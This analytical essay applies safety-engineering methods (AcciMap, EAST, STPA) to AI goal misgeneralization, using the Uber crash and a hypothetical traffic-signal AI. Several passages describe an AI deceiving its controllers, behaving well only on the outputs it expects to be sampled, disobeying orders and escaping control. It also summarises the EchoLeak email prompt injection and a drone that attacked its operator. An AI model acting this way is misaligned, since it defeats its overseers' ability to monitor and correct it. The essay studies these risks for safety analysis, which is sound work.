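| Structural | How parts of the system depend on each other | Failed classification prevented prediction of Herzberg's path, which prevented early braking |
| Organizational | Supervision, expertise and regulation | One operator in place of two, with little monitoring |
| Technological | Abilities and limits built into the machine | No hard braking once a crash was unavoidable |
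| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know and learn | Frequent encounters with pedestrians away from crosswalks prompted little improvement |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Attention to miles driven and to passengers' comfort |

One of the technological patterns, "capability constraints", covers features that reduce a machine's safety in order to improve something else. This gives analysts a name for cases where one value has displaced another, and AcciMap has no equivalent. Macrae also argues that an organization's values become part of the machines it builds, so that Uber's tendency to overlook warning signs was reproduced in a car designed in a way that discounted them.

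The argument is plausible, but it rests on one crash and partly on anonymous sources, and Macrae calls the framework provisional. The framework's patterns also overlap. Macrae treats the one-second delay both as a structural problem that lets a small disturbance grow and as a technological one that smooths the car's responses.

Macrae's practical advice, which concerns the epistemic group, is that a company should operate no more cars than it can learn from, because surprises otherwise accumulate faster than anyone can review them. A few days before the crash, an Uber manager had given similar advice, writing "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

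### A preference that nobody chose

Uber's engineers wrote the braking rule, so investigators could read it and ask why it was there. Suppose Uber had instead trained a neural network to control the whole car and had scored it correctly, with a huge penalty for hitting anyone and a small one for braking without cause. Suppose also that, in training, people crossed only at crosswalks and every sudden obstacle elsewhere was a plastic bag or steam. A network that brakes hard for people anywhere would then have earned the same score as one that never brakes hard away from a crosswalk.

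If training had produced the second network, the car might have driven smoothly into Herzberg with every part working. This would be goal misgeneralization if the network could recognize a person there and stop, as it did at crosswalks.

The lowest level of the AcciMap would look much the same, with a car that does not brake, but the box for the engineers' decision to suppress braking would disappear. The analyst could replace it with the choice of training scenes, as for CoinRun, and the approval of road tests without first testing the car with people crossing elsewhere. Neither is a decision to put a smooth ride above a pedestrian's life, so the preference the network had learned would need its own box at the equipment level.

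The analyst would also have to discover this preference by experiment, because no engineer could explain it and no document would contain it. Investigators would have to replay the scene with changes, such as adding a crosswalk or replacing the person with a bag, much as the CoinRun researchers moved the coin. Without such an experiment, an analyst who has to record how each actor contributed might well conclude that the engineers valued comfort too highly. The analyst would then recommend changing a score that was already correct, when the car needed different training scenes.

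Macrae mentions a real model that was trained to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. It learned, without anyone intending it, to rate patients who also had asthma as lower risk. The pattern in its data was real, because those patients did better when the hospital sent them straight to intensive care, as it always did. An AcciMap of the resulting danger would have to link this sensible rule on the wards to a misleading prediction. The model had predicted outcomes correctly, but using its predictions to measure who needed care was a mistake, which makes this a specification failure. The investigators' problem is the same, however, because the harmful preference came from the data and not from a decision.

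### Rasmussen's model of drift

Dangerous arrangements can also develop among people without anyone choosing them. Stanton and colleagues call this process migration, the gradual movement of work from safe to unsafe under pressure. It is the closest thing in ergonomics to a theory of optimization. It is also the only one of Rasmussen's principles that they found missing from AcciMap, and they note that a static map cannot show it.

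Rasmussen's 1997 paper describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Two gradients give this variation a direction. Managers' pressure to cut costs moves work away from economic failure, and workers' search for easier methods moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both tend to move it towards the boundary of unsafe work. Crossing that boundary may cause an accident if the step cannot be reversed.

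Protective layers can make the drift harder to notice. When one layer weakens, no accident happens as long as the others hold, so the people responsible for that layer get no warning. How close any one person is to the boundary depends on how much everyone else has let their safeguards weaken.

Uber's test programme fits this description well. Removing the second operator saved labour, and milder braking gave a smoother ride. The remaining operator saved effort by paying less attention. According to Macrae, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times, and the operator had spent 152 hours in self-driving mode. Such experience makes inattention feel safe. The operator had apparently come to rely on the software, even though the software depended on the operator in an emergency. Each change made the others more dangerous, and the combination could arise without any one person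 choosing it.

Some of this applies directly to machine learning. Training usually follows a literal gradient, repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters in whichever direction improves the score. Each adjustment is local, like a worker's shortcut, and can be made without considering the whole system. The boundary of safety is just as invisible, because the score reflects it only if the developers have included it and the training situations reach it. A value the score leaves out can therefore erode in small steps, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes.

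The comparison is weaker on speed and numbers. Rasmussen describes many people with different interests and partial knowledge who adapt over months or years. Their slowness gives auditors time to notice a trend, and one cautious person can hold the others back. A single AI system can make millions of attempts in training, and no colleague inside the process has a reason to object.

An optimizing system might also become unsafe without drifting in Rasmussen's sense. People usually reach an unsafe practice through small departures from a safe one, with near misses along the way. A system that searches widely can find an action far from anything it has done before, as the drone in the thought experiment did when it attacked its operator without any gradual escalation.

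Rasmussen's remedy therefore needs some adapting for a network in training. He thought safety campaigns hold work back only while their pressure lasts, so he preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it. Workers who can see a boundary may respect it because they understand what lies beyond. A network's developers would instead have to build the boundary into the score and the practice situations, including rare ones such as a person crossing in the dark. Simulation can supply such situations without endangering anyone, but Uber reportedly gave it low priority and paid its simulation engineers less than their colleagues.

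Drift explains goal misgeneralization less well than it explains the pursuit of an incomplete objective. The CoinRun agent kept behaving as it had in training when the researchers moved the coin, so it did not drift towards a boundary. Rasmussen's model does allow for something similar, because one actor's boundary shifts when other actors change what they do. When Uber removed the second operator from its cars, software that depended on a watchful human became more dangerous, though its code had not changed. Inspecting the software again would not have revealed this, because the change was in the staffing.

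## Loss of control of AI analysed as a control problem

STAMP, which ergonomists use alongside AcciMap and EAST, treats a system as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits. It suits cases like Uber's removal of the second operator, which weakened control of the test cars without breaking any component.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies the theory to three AI systems. In one, which researchers in Canada are developing, an AI that learns by trial and error sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person approving each dose. The AI and its pump are the controller, and the patient's blood sugar is the process they control. A dose is a control action and a glucose reading is feedback. The rule the AI uses to pick doses is its control algorithm, and its picture of how the patient's body responds is its process model. A safety constraint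 might be that blood sugar must never fall to a dangerous level. The AI is also a controlled process in another loop, where its developers choose the training and receive test results.

STPA, the hazard analysis built on this theory, has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint. They then draw the control structure, work out when each control action would be unsafe, and look for the causes of each unsafe action.

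The table below gives an AI example of each of the four kinds of unsafe control action. The insulin and sepsis examples come from Rismani and colleagues. The coding agent comes from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), and the monitoring agent from *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025).

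| Unsafe control action | AI example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when it should | An insulin system does not release a dose that the patient needs |
| The controller acts, and the action creates a hazard | A warning system for sepsis in premature infants raises a false alarm and misleads the physician |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | Safety staff shut down a coding agent after it has already produced harmful output |
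| The controller continues for too long or stops too soon | Operators suspend a faulty monitoring agent, then wrongly decide it is safe and put it back to work |

Whether an action is unsafe depends on the circumstances, so analysts include them in each entry. A dose of insulin that is appropriate after a meal may be dangerous on an empty stomach. An STPA entry can describe an order that arrives, has exactly its intended effect and still does harm, whereas broken-links analysis starts from a message that does not arrive. In the coding example, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that the staff may recognize the danger in time but respond too late because of the company's approval procedure. This can happen without any component failing. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking would fit in the same row of the table.

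STPA can also capture unstated values because the analysis starts with losses, which Rismani and colleagues define as the violation or disregard of something a stakeholder values. For the insulin system, they list the patient's life and health, quality of life (comfort and autonomy), efficiency, and money. If the AI kept blood sugar in range but made the patient uncomfortable, the analyst could record that as a loss of quality of life. Rismani and colleagues recommend that analysts look for losses in published lists of harms, industry regulations, and research with affected communities, rather than rely on their own ideas.

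The list still depends on whose losses count. Carlucci and colleagues define their six losses from the point of view of the AI company's stakeholders. They assign loss of life and loss of control over critical infrastructure to a higher-level system, society, which they do not analyse. They reasonably chose this boundary because a wider one would have made the analysis too diffuse, but such a choice can exclude a value before anyone has drawn a diagram.

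### A list of ways to lose control

Barrett and colleagues, working through the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, wanted to give safety managers a set of prompts for finding how an AI system could escape control. They assume the simplest control structure, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI. Commands reach the process through an actuator, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, and information comes back through a sensor, such as a sample of the AI's outputs. The analysis covers only the AI's operating phase.

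The researchers took each part of this loop in turn and asked how an advanced AI could make it inadequate. They collected the answers in a table of about two dozen rows, supplemented by longer descriptions. These are some of their scenarios:

| Part of the loop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Controllers' rules for acting | People know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much to do so |
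| Controllers' model of the process | People underestimate the AI, so their safeguards suit a weaker system |
| Actuator | An update takes so long to approve and install that the danger has changed |
| Controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers and follows only the commands that fit |
| Sensor | The AI gives a false account of what it is doing |

A safety manager reads each row from the hazard back to its cause, which keeps the analysis manageable. A regulator can instead start from a property of AI, such as deception, and trace what it might lead to. The rows are possibilities the researchers thought of, with no evidence of how often each occurs. Barrett and colleagues say the list is incomplete and that they did not compare their approach with others.

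They tried the prompts on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bomb attacks. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats. In one scenario, they order the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, and ignores the order. The controllers notice and force the change through, which makes the agency more likely to miss an attack. Everyone is trying to prevent bombings and all the equipment works, but the controllers' understanding of the system is incomplete.

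In another scenario, the agent's developers have trained it to value privacy highly, so it withholds flags that would identify people and misses serious threats. The only loss listed is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. The analysis doesn't count harm to the privacy of the people under surveillance as a loss, and treats the agent's concern for privacy only as a fault. A civil liberties lawyer would probably have listed the loss of privacy too, and the scenario would then have shown a conflict between two things people care about.

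Barrett and colleagues do not analyse the managers and regulators above the human controllers, interactions among several AI agents, AI that assists or replaces the controllers, or people who deliberately undermine control. They also set aside AI systems that change their own training and every phase of an AI's life except operation. They say that the framework does not attempt to address alignment, and that nobody knows whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. These limits keep the table short, but they exclude training, where goal misgeneralization begins.

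Carlucci and colleagues, who share an author with the earlier paper, add some of the missing layers. They model an AI company in which a safety team oversees software engineers, the engineers direct a coding agent, and the agent changes the company's code. In public documents from AI developers, which they used as evidence, they found a named authority that could expand an AI's deployment but no named person or team that could reduce or pause it. Companies may well have such people without saying so.

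The same study uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm from ordinary variation in people's work. In one example, a company upgrades its coding agent but leaves its monitoring tuned to the old model. In another, a careful reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and ends up checking that the two match instead of judging the code independently. A search for broken parts could easily miss both. The researchers have not confirmed that either happens in practice, and they say other analysts would probably draw a different structure and find different hazards.

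### Recorded incidents and missing evidence

CAST applies the method to accidents that have already happened. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what AI agents do, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free because investigators ask why and how an accident happened rather than who caused it. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, examines 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI.

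Walsh and Schulker found seven kinds of loss and fourteen hazards. The most common losses were deaths, injuries and property damage. These came mainly from AI systems that move, such as vehicles, usually because a machine did not keep a safe distance. People also lost freedom, income or benefits when AI informed decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The losses and hazards were not specific to AI, but Walsh and Schulker suggest that the unsafe actions and their causes may be.

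Walsh and Schulker chose cases of tangible harm or near misses from a part of the database that others had already classified, so their counts do not measure how common each loss is. Less tangible losses, such as loss of privacy or dignity, were unlikely to appear in the sample.

One full CAST analysis covered an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra medical care. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile joined automatically, and doctors evaluated those above the 55th. The developers had trained the algorithm on insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use essential care less, so their costs understate their need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients.

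Walsh and Schulker examine what each controller was responsible for, what it did and why. The engineers chose to predict cost partly because they had no better measure and knew little about the medical and social context. Administrators approved a model whose workings they could not see. Doctors trusted it and may have shared its bias. None of them received feedback on how well the model worked in use. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymized results. They also consider giving doctors the final decision, but point out that this would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

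This was a specification failure, since the algorithm predicted what its developers told it to predict. CAST explained the failure well, tracing it back to the choice of training data. But a separate study of the patients had already discovered the harm, and the engineers' choice to predict cost was on record, whereas a wrongly learned goal would not be.

An account of what happened is enough to count losses, but a full CAST analysis also requires the reasons for each controller's actions, which public incident records rarely include. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the AI Incident Database draws on news articles and lacks the logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need. For example, the database attributes one chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", but the record doesn't show whether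 the instructions to human raters played a part. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, calls for a mandatory, government-run repository of verified first-hand reports.

Ezell and colleagues list what developers should keep for investigators. The last column of the table below applies their list to the search for a learned goal.

| Information | What it includes | What it could reveal about the goal |
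|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, other inputs, written reasoning, actions | What the agent did, and sometimes a plan it wrote down |
| System documents and access | Training data and methods, changes between versions, access to the exact model | What training rewarded, and how the agent behaves when investigators change the situation |
| Tool information | Permissions, errors, the state of each tool before and after use | Whether a faulty or missing tool explains the action |

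They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for its user's own, which would be a failure of understanding, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway, which would be a failure to refuse. Public information does not show which happened.

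Access to the model probably matters most for investigating a learned goal. The agent's written reasoning can help, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action. To test for a suspected goal, an investigator has to run the same version of the agent in altered situations. If the logs still exist, they might show which situations to try. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation of its rules, and that some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing by default. If a wrong goal does harm slowly, the logs could be deleted before anyone notices.

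Many cases of goal misgeneralization may never reach an investigator. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, so the definition would not cover an agent that skilfully pursued the wrong goal without hurting anyone. California's SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured. The paper also cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitoring misses many of them.

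### Where training fits in a control diagram

This method comes closer than the others considered so far to separating the goal people gave an AI from the goal it learned. Barrett and colleagues describe two cases in which the tests before release look fine. In the first, the developers want X but reward something slightly different. In the second, the AI comes out of training pursuing Y, although everyone believes it pursues X. These cases broadly match specification failure and goal misgeneralization, though the second assumes that training has produced an optimizer inside the AI, which Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require.

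Barrett and colleagues classify both cases, a badly specified objective and a badly learned goal, as false beliefs about the AI in the human controllers' model of the process. This works for an operator, who is in danger either way, but it hides the difference from whoever has to repair the system. The label in their sample row makes this worse. The row describes an AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended and gives the underlying cause as "outer misalignment", the AI safety term for a badly specified objective. The description fits a badly learned goal equally well, but an engineer who followed the label would check the reward.

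The chat-monitoring agent that valued privacy could have either fault. Its developers may have rewarded it for protecting privacy even when that meant missing a threat, in which case they would have to change the reward. Or they may have rewarded it correctly for flagging threats, but none of the threats in its training came from people whom a flag would identify. An agent that put privacy first would then have earned the same reward as one that put safety first, and the remedy would be to add training chats in which the two conflict. The only cause given in the scenario is the high value placed on privacy in training, which is not enough to tell which remedy applies.

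An analyst could record the difference by drawing training as a separate control loop. Rismani and colleagues draw development loops and observe that developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns. In a training loop for the privacy agent, the developers are the controllers, their choice of training chats is a control action, and test results are the feedback. The unsafe action would be roughly that the developers approve a set of chats in which privacy and safety never conflict, for an agent that will face such conflicts in use. The entry is valid even though the reward is correct and reaches the agent in full, because the circumstances make the action unsafe. One cause would be that the developers' process model contains only the intended goal.

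This is an advantage over a network of messages, but a limited one. The analyst still has to think of privacy as a possible rival goal before noticing that the training chats never test it. The loop also shows only that training could have produced either agent, not why it produced this one. Because chance plays a part, a second training run on the same chats might produce an agent with the intended goal, even though every box and arrow in the loop would be the same.

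### When the AI anticipates its controllers

The level of liquid in a chemical plant's tank does not depend on what the operator believes about it, so an accurate gauge is good evidence of the level. But if an AI can predict what its controllers will check, its predictions can affect what they see. Barrett and colleagues imagine the chat-monitoring agent behaving well on the chats it expects the controllers to sample and ignoring their commands elsewhere. The samples, though genuine, then no longer represent the agent's work as a whole.

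An analyst can record this as a scenario in STPA, and Barrett and colleagues list it under deception, but the control diagram fits it less well. The agent has everything a controller needs in STAMP: a goal, a model of the people who supervise it, reports that influence them and feedback from their reactions. An analyst could draw a second loop with the people as the controlled process, and ask when each of the agent's reports would be missing, harmful, badly timed or continued for too long. Barrett and colleagues' structure has no such loop because it places the AI only inside the controlled process.

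Rismani and colleagues allow a component to change roles. Their sepsis alarm officially supports physicians, but if a hospital required physicians to act on it, the alarm would in effect control them. An analyst could identify that change by reading the hospital's rule, but an AI's influence over its supervisors might be visible only in the decisions they make.

A second loop also covers only the actions that the analyst lists, and an AI that searches for its own means may find others. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after Leveson's book on STAMP, argues that a capable AI could act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it, for example by lobbying regulators or influencing public debate. It concludes that the analysis may become a security problem, with an opponent, as well as a safety problem. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FRAM, whose users assume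 that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, not from "deliberate optimisation against the controls".

Barrett and colleagues partly answer the concern that an AI could deceive its controllers or know more than they do. Employees can also deceive their managers, and a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. Analysts have applied STPA to such organizations. Barrett and colleagues concede that an AI may differ in speed, in how hard it optimizes and in how widely it can deceive. Organizations also rely on employees to check each other, which works less well when the worker and the checker are copies of the same model.

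The controllers also struggle to interpret disobedience, because it looks the same whatever causes it. The agent that disobeyed to prevent a flood of false alarms and the agent that put privacy first both left chats unflagged. Enforcing the order would be a mistake in the first case but might correct the problem in the second. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause if the agent can predict which explanation its controllers will accept.

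A control diagram can at least show which feedback does not pass through the AI. In the chat-monitoring example, the controllers sometimes learn of a bomb threat from other sources and check whether the agent flagged it. The agent does not help produce this information, so a threat it should have flagged but did not is evidence that the agent is not working as intended. This check is possible only for threats that someone else has noticed.

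## One wrongly learned goal drawn with every method

Analysts have applied these methods to different aircraft, road networks and crashes, which makes their results hard to compare. Applying every method to the same hypothetical failure makes the comparison easier. Suppose a city trains an AI to set its traffic signals. The reward subtracts points for crashes, vehicle delay and the time pedestrians wait to cross, which are the things the city cares about.

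In the districts used for training, one plan is best for everybody. This is plausible, since *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that signals trained in simulation cut pedestrians' average wait to 2.1 seconds, from 5.9 seconds with ordinary signals. The city then extends the AI to a new district, where a wide main road separates homes from a school. There, long green lights help drivers but keep pedestrians waiting at the kerb.

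Suppose the city counts each crash in a year as 10 points and each second of average delay or waiting as 1 point, so that

cost = 10 × crashes + vehicle delay + wait on foot.

The lowest cost is best. The last column leaves out the wait on foot.

| Plan | Crashes a year | Vehicle delay (seconds) | Wait on foot (seconds) | Intended cost | Cost to vehicles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training districts) | 2 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
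| B (training districts) | 4 | 55 | 90 | 185 | 95 |
| C (new district) | 5 | 50 | 30 | 130 | 100 |
| D (new district) | 3 | 35 | 180 | 245 | 65 |

Plan A beats plan B on every measure, so an AI that serves everyone and an AI that serves only vehicles both choose it and earn the same reward. In the new district, plan C better meets the intended goal, but an AI that has learned to serve vehicles chooses plan D, and pedestrians wait three minutes. This is goal misgeneralization rather than incompetence, because the AI still detects pedestrians and predicts their waits correctly, and its developers could quickly retune it to choose plan C.

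The verdict depends on the weights. If *c*, *v* and *p* are the weights on crashes, vehicle delay and waiting on foot, the intended goal favours C only when

2*c* + 15*v* < 150*p*.

With *v* and *p* set to 1, this holds as long as a crash counts for less than 67.5 points. A city that gave crashes more weight would prefer D, so an AI that chose D would be doing what the city wanted. Some people would reasonably give crashes more weight, since D has two fewer of them. An analyst can't call D a failure until someone decides how much a crash matters compared with a wait.

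The AI also doesn't have to ignore people on foot completely to choose D. With the other weights unchanged, it does so whenever the weight on their waiting is below 35/150, or about 0.23. Shah and colleagues describe some of their agents' possible goals as a spectrum from the intended goal to a fully wrong one, and the AI's possible goals here also form a spectrum. Training on A and B could not have narrowed this range, because A is the best plan under any goal that counts at least one of the three harms as bad.

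### Four drawings of the same failure

An analyst who wanted an abstraction hierarchy for the signals could start from the published one for the road system of Queensland, Australia, in *Using the abstraction hierarchy* (Salmon, Read and colleagues, 2019). It lists two purposes for the road system, economic growth and access, and fifteen values, including crashes, injuries, journey times and user experience. None of the values is specifically the time people wait to cross, though journey times could include it.

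Including pedestrian delay in the "journey times" node would hide the failure in a district with heavy traffic. Compared with plan C, plan D cuts each vehicle's delay by 15 seconds and adds 150 seconds to each pedestrian's. If vehicles outnumber pedestrians by more than ten to one, the average delay across both groups falls, and the node shows an improvement.

The analyst might therefore add a separate node, "short waits on foot", to include the sacrificed value in the drawing. Breaking this node gives the right harm, but its links lead down to "detect people waiting" and then to push buttons and cameras, so the analyst will probably recommend more reliable buttons. As with the drone that attacked its operator, the drawing omits the learned preference, and it would be the same for an AI that chose C.

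Including the node takes little foresight, since pedestrians are an obvious group of road users. It takes more foresight to suspect that an AI with working detectors would sacrifice their time. Salmon and colleagues came close to this reasoning when they looked for nodes that contribute to crashes. They picked "manage throughput" because prioritizing vehicle flow can produce intersections where vehicles and vulnerable road users do not mix safely, a harm that comes from pursuing a function rather than losing it.

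For EAST, the analyst would draw tasks such as setting the reward, training the AI, running the signals and monitoring the results. The agents would include the developer, the city's transport department, the AI, drivers and pedestrians. The information would include crash reports, vehicle delays, pedestrian waiting times, complaints and the reward itself. The analyst would have to add pedestrian waiting times deliberately. McLean and colleagues listed 41 pieces of information for their road manager, and none is specifically about pedestrian waiting times, though "trip data" or "user data" might cover them.

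Breaking the links would then produce an entry such as "waiting times do not pass from the crossings to the AI, so people wait too long", but in the hypothetical case the waiting times do reach the AI. A more useful entry would be "complaints do not reach the transport department, so nobody checks the signals". This entry does not explain the harm, but acting on it could help end the harm sooner.

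Nobody told the department that the best plan for drivers had also been the best plan for pedestrians in every training district, and this omission mattered. An analyst could list "conflicts covered in training" as information that should pass from the developer to the department, and then break that link. This is easy with hindsight, but beforehand the analyst would have to suspect that training had left out conflicts between drivers' and pedestrians' interests, and would then already have found most of the problem.

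An AcciMap explains an accident, and plan D causes fewer crashes than plan C. An investigator who started from one of D's three crashes might never look at the waiting times. The analyst would have to treat the three-minute wait as the event, or hold off until someone lost patience, crossed against the lights and was hit.

Starting from the wait, the analyst might write the following boxes:

| Level | Possible contributing factor |
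|---|---|
| Government | Road targets mention crashes and congestion, but not walking |
| Regulators and associations | No standard requires tests in which drivers' and walkers' interests conflict |
| Company and city management | The developer chooses training districts with good sensors; the city approves the extension |
| Technical and operational management | Engineers check that detectors work in the new district, but do not retest the AI's choices |
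| Work on the street | Control-room staff watch crashes and vehicle delay |
| Equipment and surroundings | Signals hold people for three minutes beside a wide road |

The map explains well how the AI came to be in the district, but it does not explain why the AI preferred D unless the analyst adds a box for that preference and finds evidence for it. Nearly everything here depends on hindsight, including the decision to draw the map.

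An analyst using STPA could list three losses: deaths and injuries, wasted travel time, and reduced access to places across a road. A hazard might be that pedestrians cannot cross within a reasonable time, and the constraint might be a maximum average wait of 60 seconds. Plans A and C meet that limit, but D does not. Anyone who measured the waits would see that D violates the constraint, whatever the AI had learned.

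For the AI, an unsafe control action would be "keeps the light green for traffic too long while people are waiting to cross". For the city, it would be "extends the AI to a district where drivers and pedestrians compete for time, after training it only where they did not". A scenario from Barrett and colleagues could help find the cause. The people in charge assume that training still applies after the surroundings have changed, and their monitoring does not detect that the AI now behaves differently.

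An analyst could make these entries before anyone had waited three minutes. The analyst would still need to foresee that drivers and pedestrians might compete in the new district, but could learn that from a site visit. The preference for vehicles would appear only as a mistaken belief the city held about the AI.

### The same behaviour from an incomplete reward

Suppose the reward never included waiting on foot. The training districts, the plans and the AI's choices stay the same. The AI chooses A over B because A's penalty is 60 points and B's is 95, and it chooses D over C because D's penalty is 65 and C's is 100. This is a specification failure, although nobody watching the streets could tell this AI from the other one.

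It is also much closer to current research practice. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on learned control of traffic signals at several intersections. Only two included pedestrians or other ways of travelling in the reward. Of the papers in its tables, twelve used only the length of vehicle queues, and only one used a measure of collision risk. An investigator who found a real AI making people wait three minutes should therefore probably begin by reading the reward.

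The difference matters when the city retrains the AI. If the reward is correct, adding the new district to the training set teaches the AI that D is a mistake, because D loses 245 points and C loses 130. If the reward leaves out waiting on foot, the same retraining teaches it that D is right. A city that misjudged the cause could pay for retraining that reinforces the problem.

The abstraction hierarchy of the road system cannot distinguish the two versions, because the values in it are the road system's, not the AI's. An analyst could add the terms of the reward as a second set of values, labeled as the AI's. With the incomplete reward, the drawing would then show a gap beside "short waits on foot". With the correct reward, it would show no gap and would wrongly suggest that nothing was wrong with the AI.

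EAST has a similar bias. If the analyst treats the reward as one piece of information, it arrives in both versions and the networks are identical. If the analyst enters each term of the reward separately, the incomplete-reward version contains a real broken link, because the city's concern for pedestrians never reached the engineers who wrote the reward. That link is intact in the correct-reward version.

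Investigators drawing an AcciMap can tell the two versions apart if they obtain the reward and the training records. The developer's level would contain "reward leaves out waiting on foot" in one map and "training districts never make drivers and people on foot compete" in the other. But the method does not require investigators to look at either document, and a hurried team could write only "AI favours vehicles" at the bottom of both maps.

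An STPA analyst who includes development can separate the two versions most clearly, even before the AI goes into use. Writing the reward and choosing the training districts are different control actions, and either can be unsafe on its own. An analyst who draws only the AI's operation would lose this advantage, because the city holds the same false belief about the AI in both versions.

All four methods therefore work better when the reward is incomplete, because an analyst can find the omission by reading the reward. When the reward is correct, the evidence is in what the training districts had in common, and someone has to compare them with the new district to see it.

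### The methods against the three questions

The table below gives the results for the correct-reward version. Waiting on foot counts as an unstated value here, even though the reward includes it, because it is missing from the goal the AI pursues.

| Method | Does it show the unstated value? | Does it separate the given goal from the learned one? | Does it show harm when nothing is broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
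| Abstraction hierarchy with broken nodes | Yes, if waiting on foot has its own node | No; the drawing is the same whatever the AI has learned | Partly; it shows the harm but leads the analyst towards faulty equipment |
| EAST with broken links | Partly, as waiting times and complaints | No; the reward appears only as a message | No; each entry begins with information that does not arrive |
| AcciMap | Only if the analyst treats the long wait as the accident | Only if the analyst adds a box for the preference | Partly; it can include sound-looking decisions, but usually after the harm |
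| STPA | Yes, as a loss | Partly; a training loop shows how the two could differ, but not what the AI learned | Yes; an action can be unsafe because of its circumstances |

STPA does best, but the comparison favours it somewhat, because STPA is built around decisions and the traffic case contains an obvious one, to extend the AI to a new place. In the simulated grid where the agent ran out of monsters, nobody moved the agent, so an analyst would have had no deployment decision to examine at the moment things went wrong.

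### Shared blind spots

None of the methods has a standard place for a learned goal. An analyst could add a box for one to any of the drawings, but would then have to find out what the goal is. The choice of D is not enough to identify it, because an AI that cared only about crashes and an AI that cared only about vehicle delay would both choose D.

Asking the AI would not settle the matter either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that training which rewards correct answers can produce an agent that says what its evaluators would judge to be true rather than what it believes. This can happen even if the evaluators make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make some elsewhere and nothing else in the training favors one equally capable agent over another. An AI trained to answer questions about its signal plans might say that it gives pedestrians their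 full weight because the city's engineers would mark that answer as correct.

Machine learning researchers run experiments to find out what an agent has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained in mazes to seek objects of a particular colour and shape, in some cases one object and then another. The researchers place the agents in new mazes, observe which objects they prefer, and test how well a model predicts those preferences from the agents' training. An equivalent experiment would offer the traffic AI many pairs of plans like C and D and record where its choice changes. The ergonomics procedures contain no such step, so the contents of the box would remain a guess.

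The drawings also have fixed links, while an optimizing AI can change which links matter. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, the trained crossings learned to coordinate with each other and switched more than five times as often as signals on a fixed timetable, although the reward did not explicitly favour more switching. This behaviour was useful, but a diagram showing each crossing as a separate controller would have been out of date by the end of training.

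In the hypothetical district, the AI could change the links without touching any equipment. Some people who face a three-minute wait will cross elsewhere, drive or stay at home. The link from people on foot to the detectors is still in the diagram, but it carries less information about them. If the city measured total waiting instead of the average, this loss of pedestrians could look like an improvement. Waits under D are six times as long as under C, so the total is lower under D once more than five in six people have stopped crossing there.

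Analysts can redraw their diagrams, and Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes. But such a procedure usually begins when a person decides to change something. Here the change comes from the AI's ordinary operation, and only an audit that counted the people who no longer cross would find it.

A third blind spot is the analysts' list of values. Salmon and colleagues drew up theirs with four researchers and checked it in a workshop of seven, changing or removing any node on which they did not all agree. Requiring unanimity keeps out idiosyncratic entries, but it could also exclude a value that only one participant had reason to notice.

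The three measures in the traffic example cover how long people wait to cross, but not how long the lights give them to cross. A plan could shorten the crossing time, score well on everything in the table, and leave an older person stranded halfway. A more complete list would close this gap but leave others. A fair reply is that every way of assessing safety depends on somebody's list, and a method with a row for values at least makes the list public, so that a person who walks slowly can read it and object.

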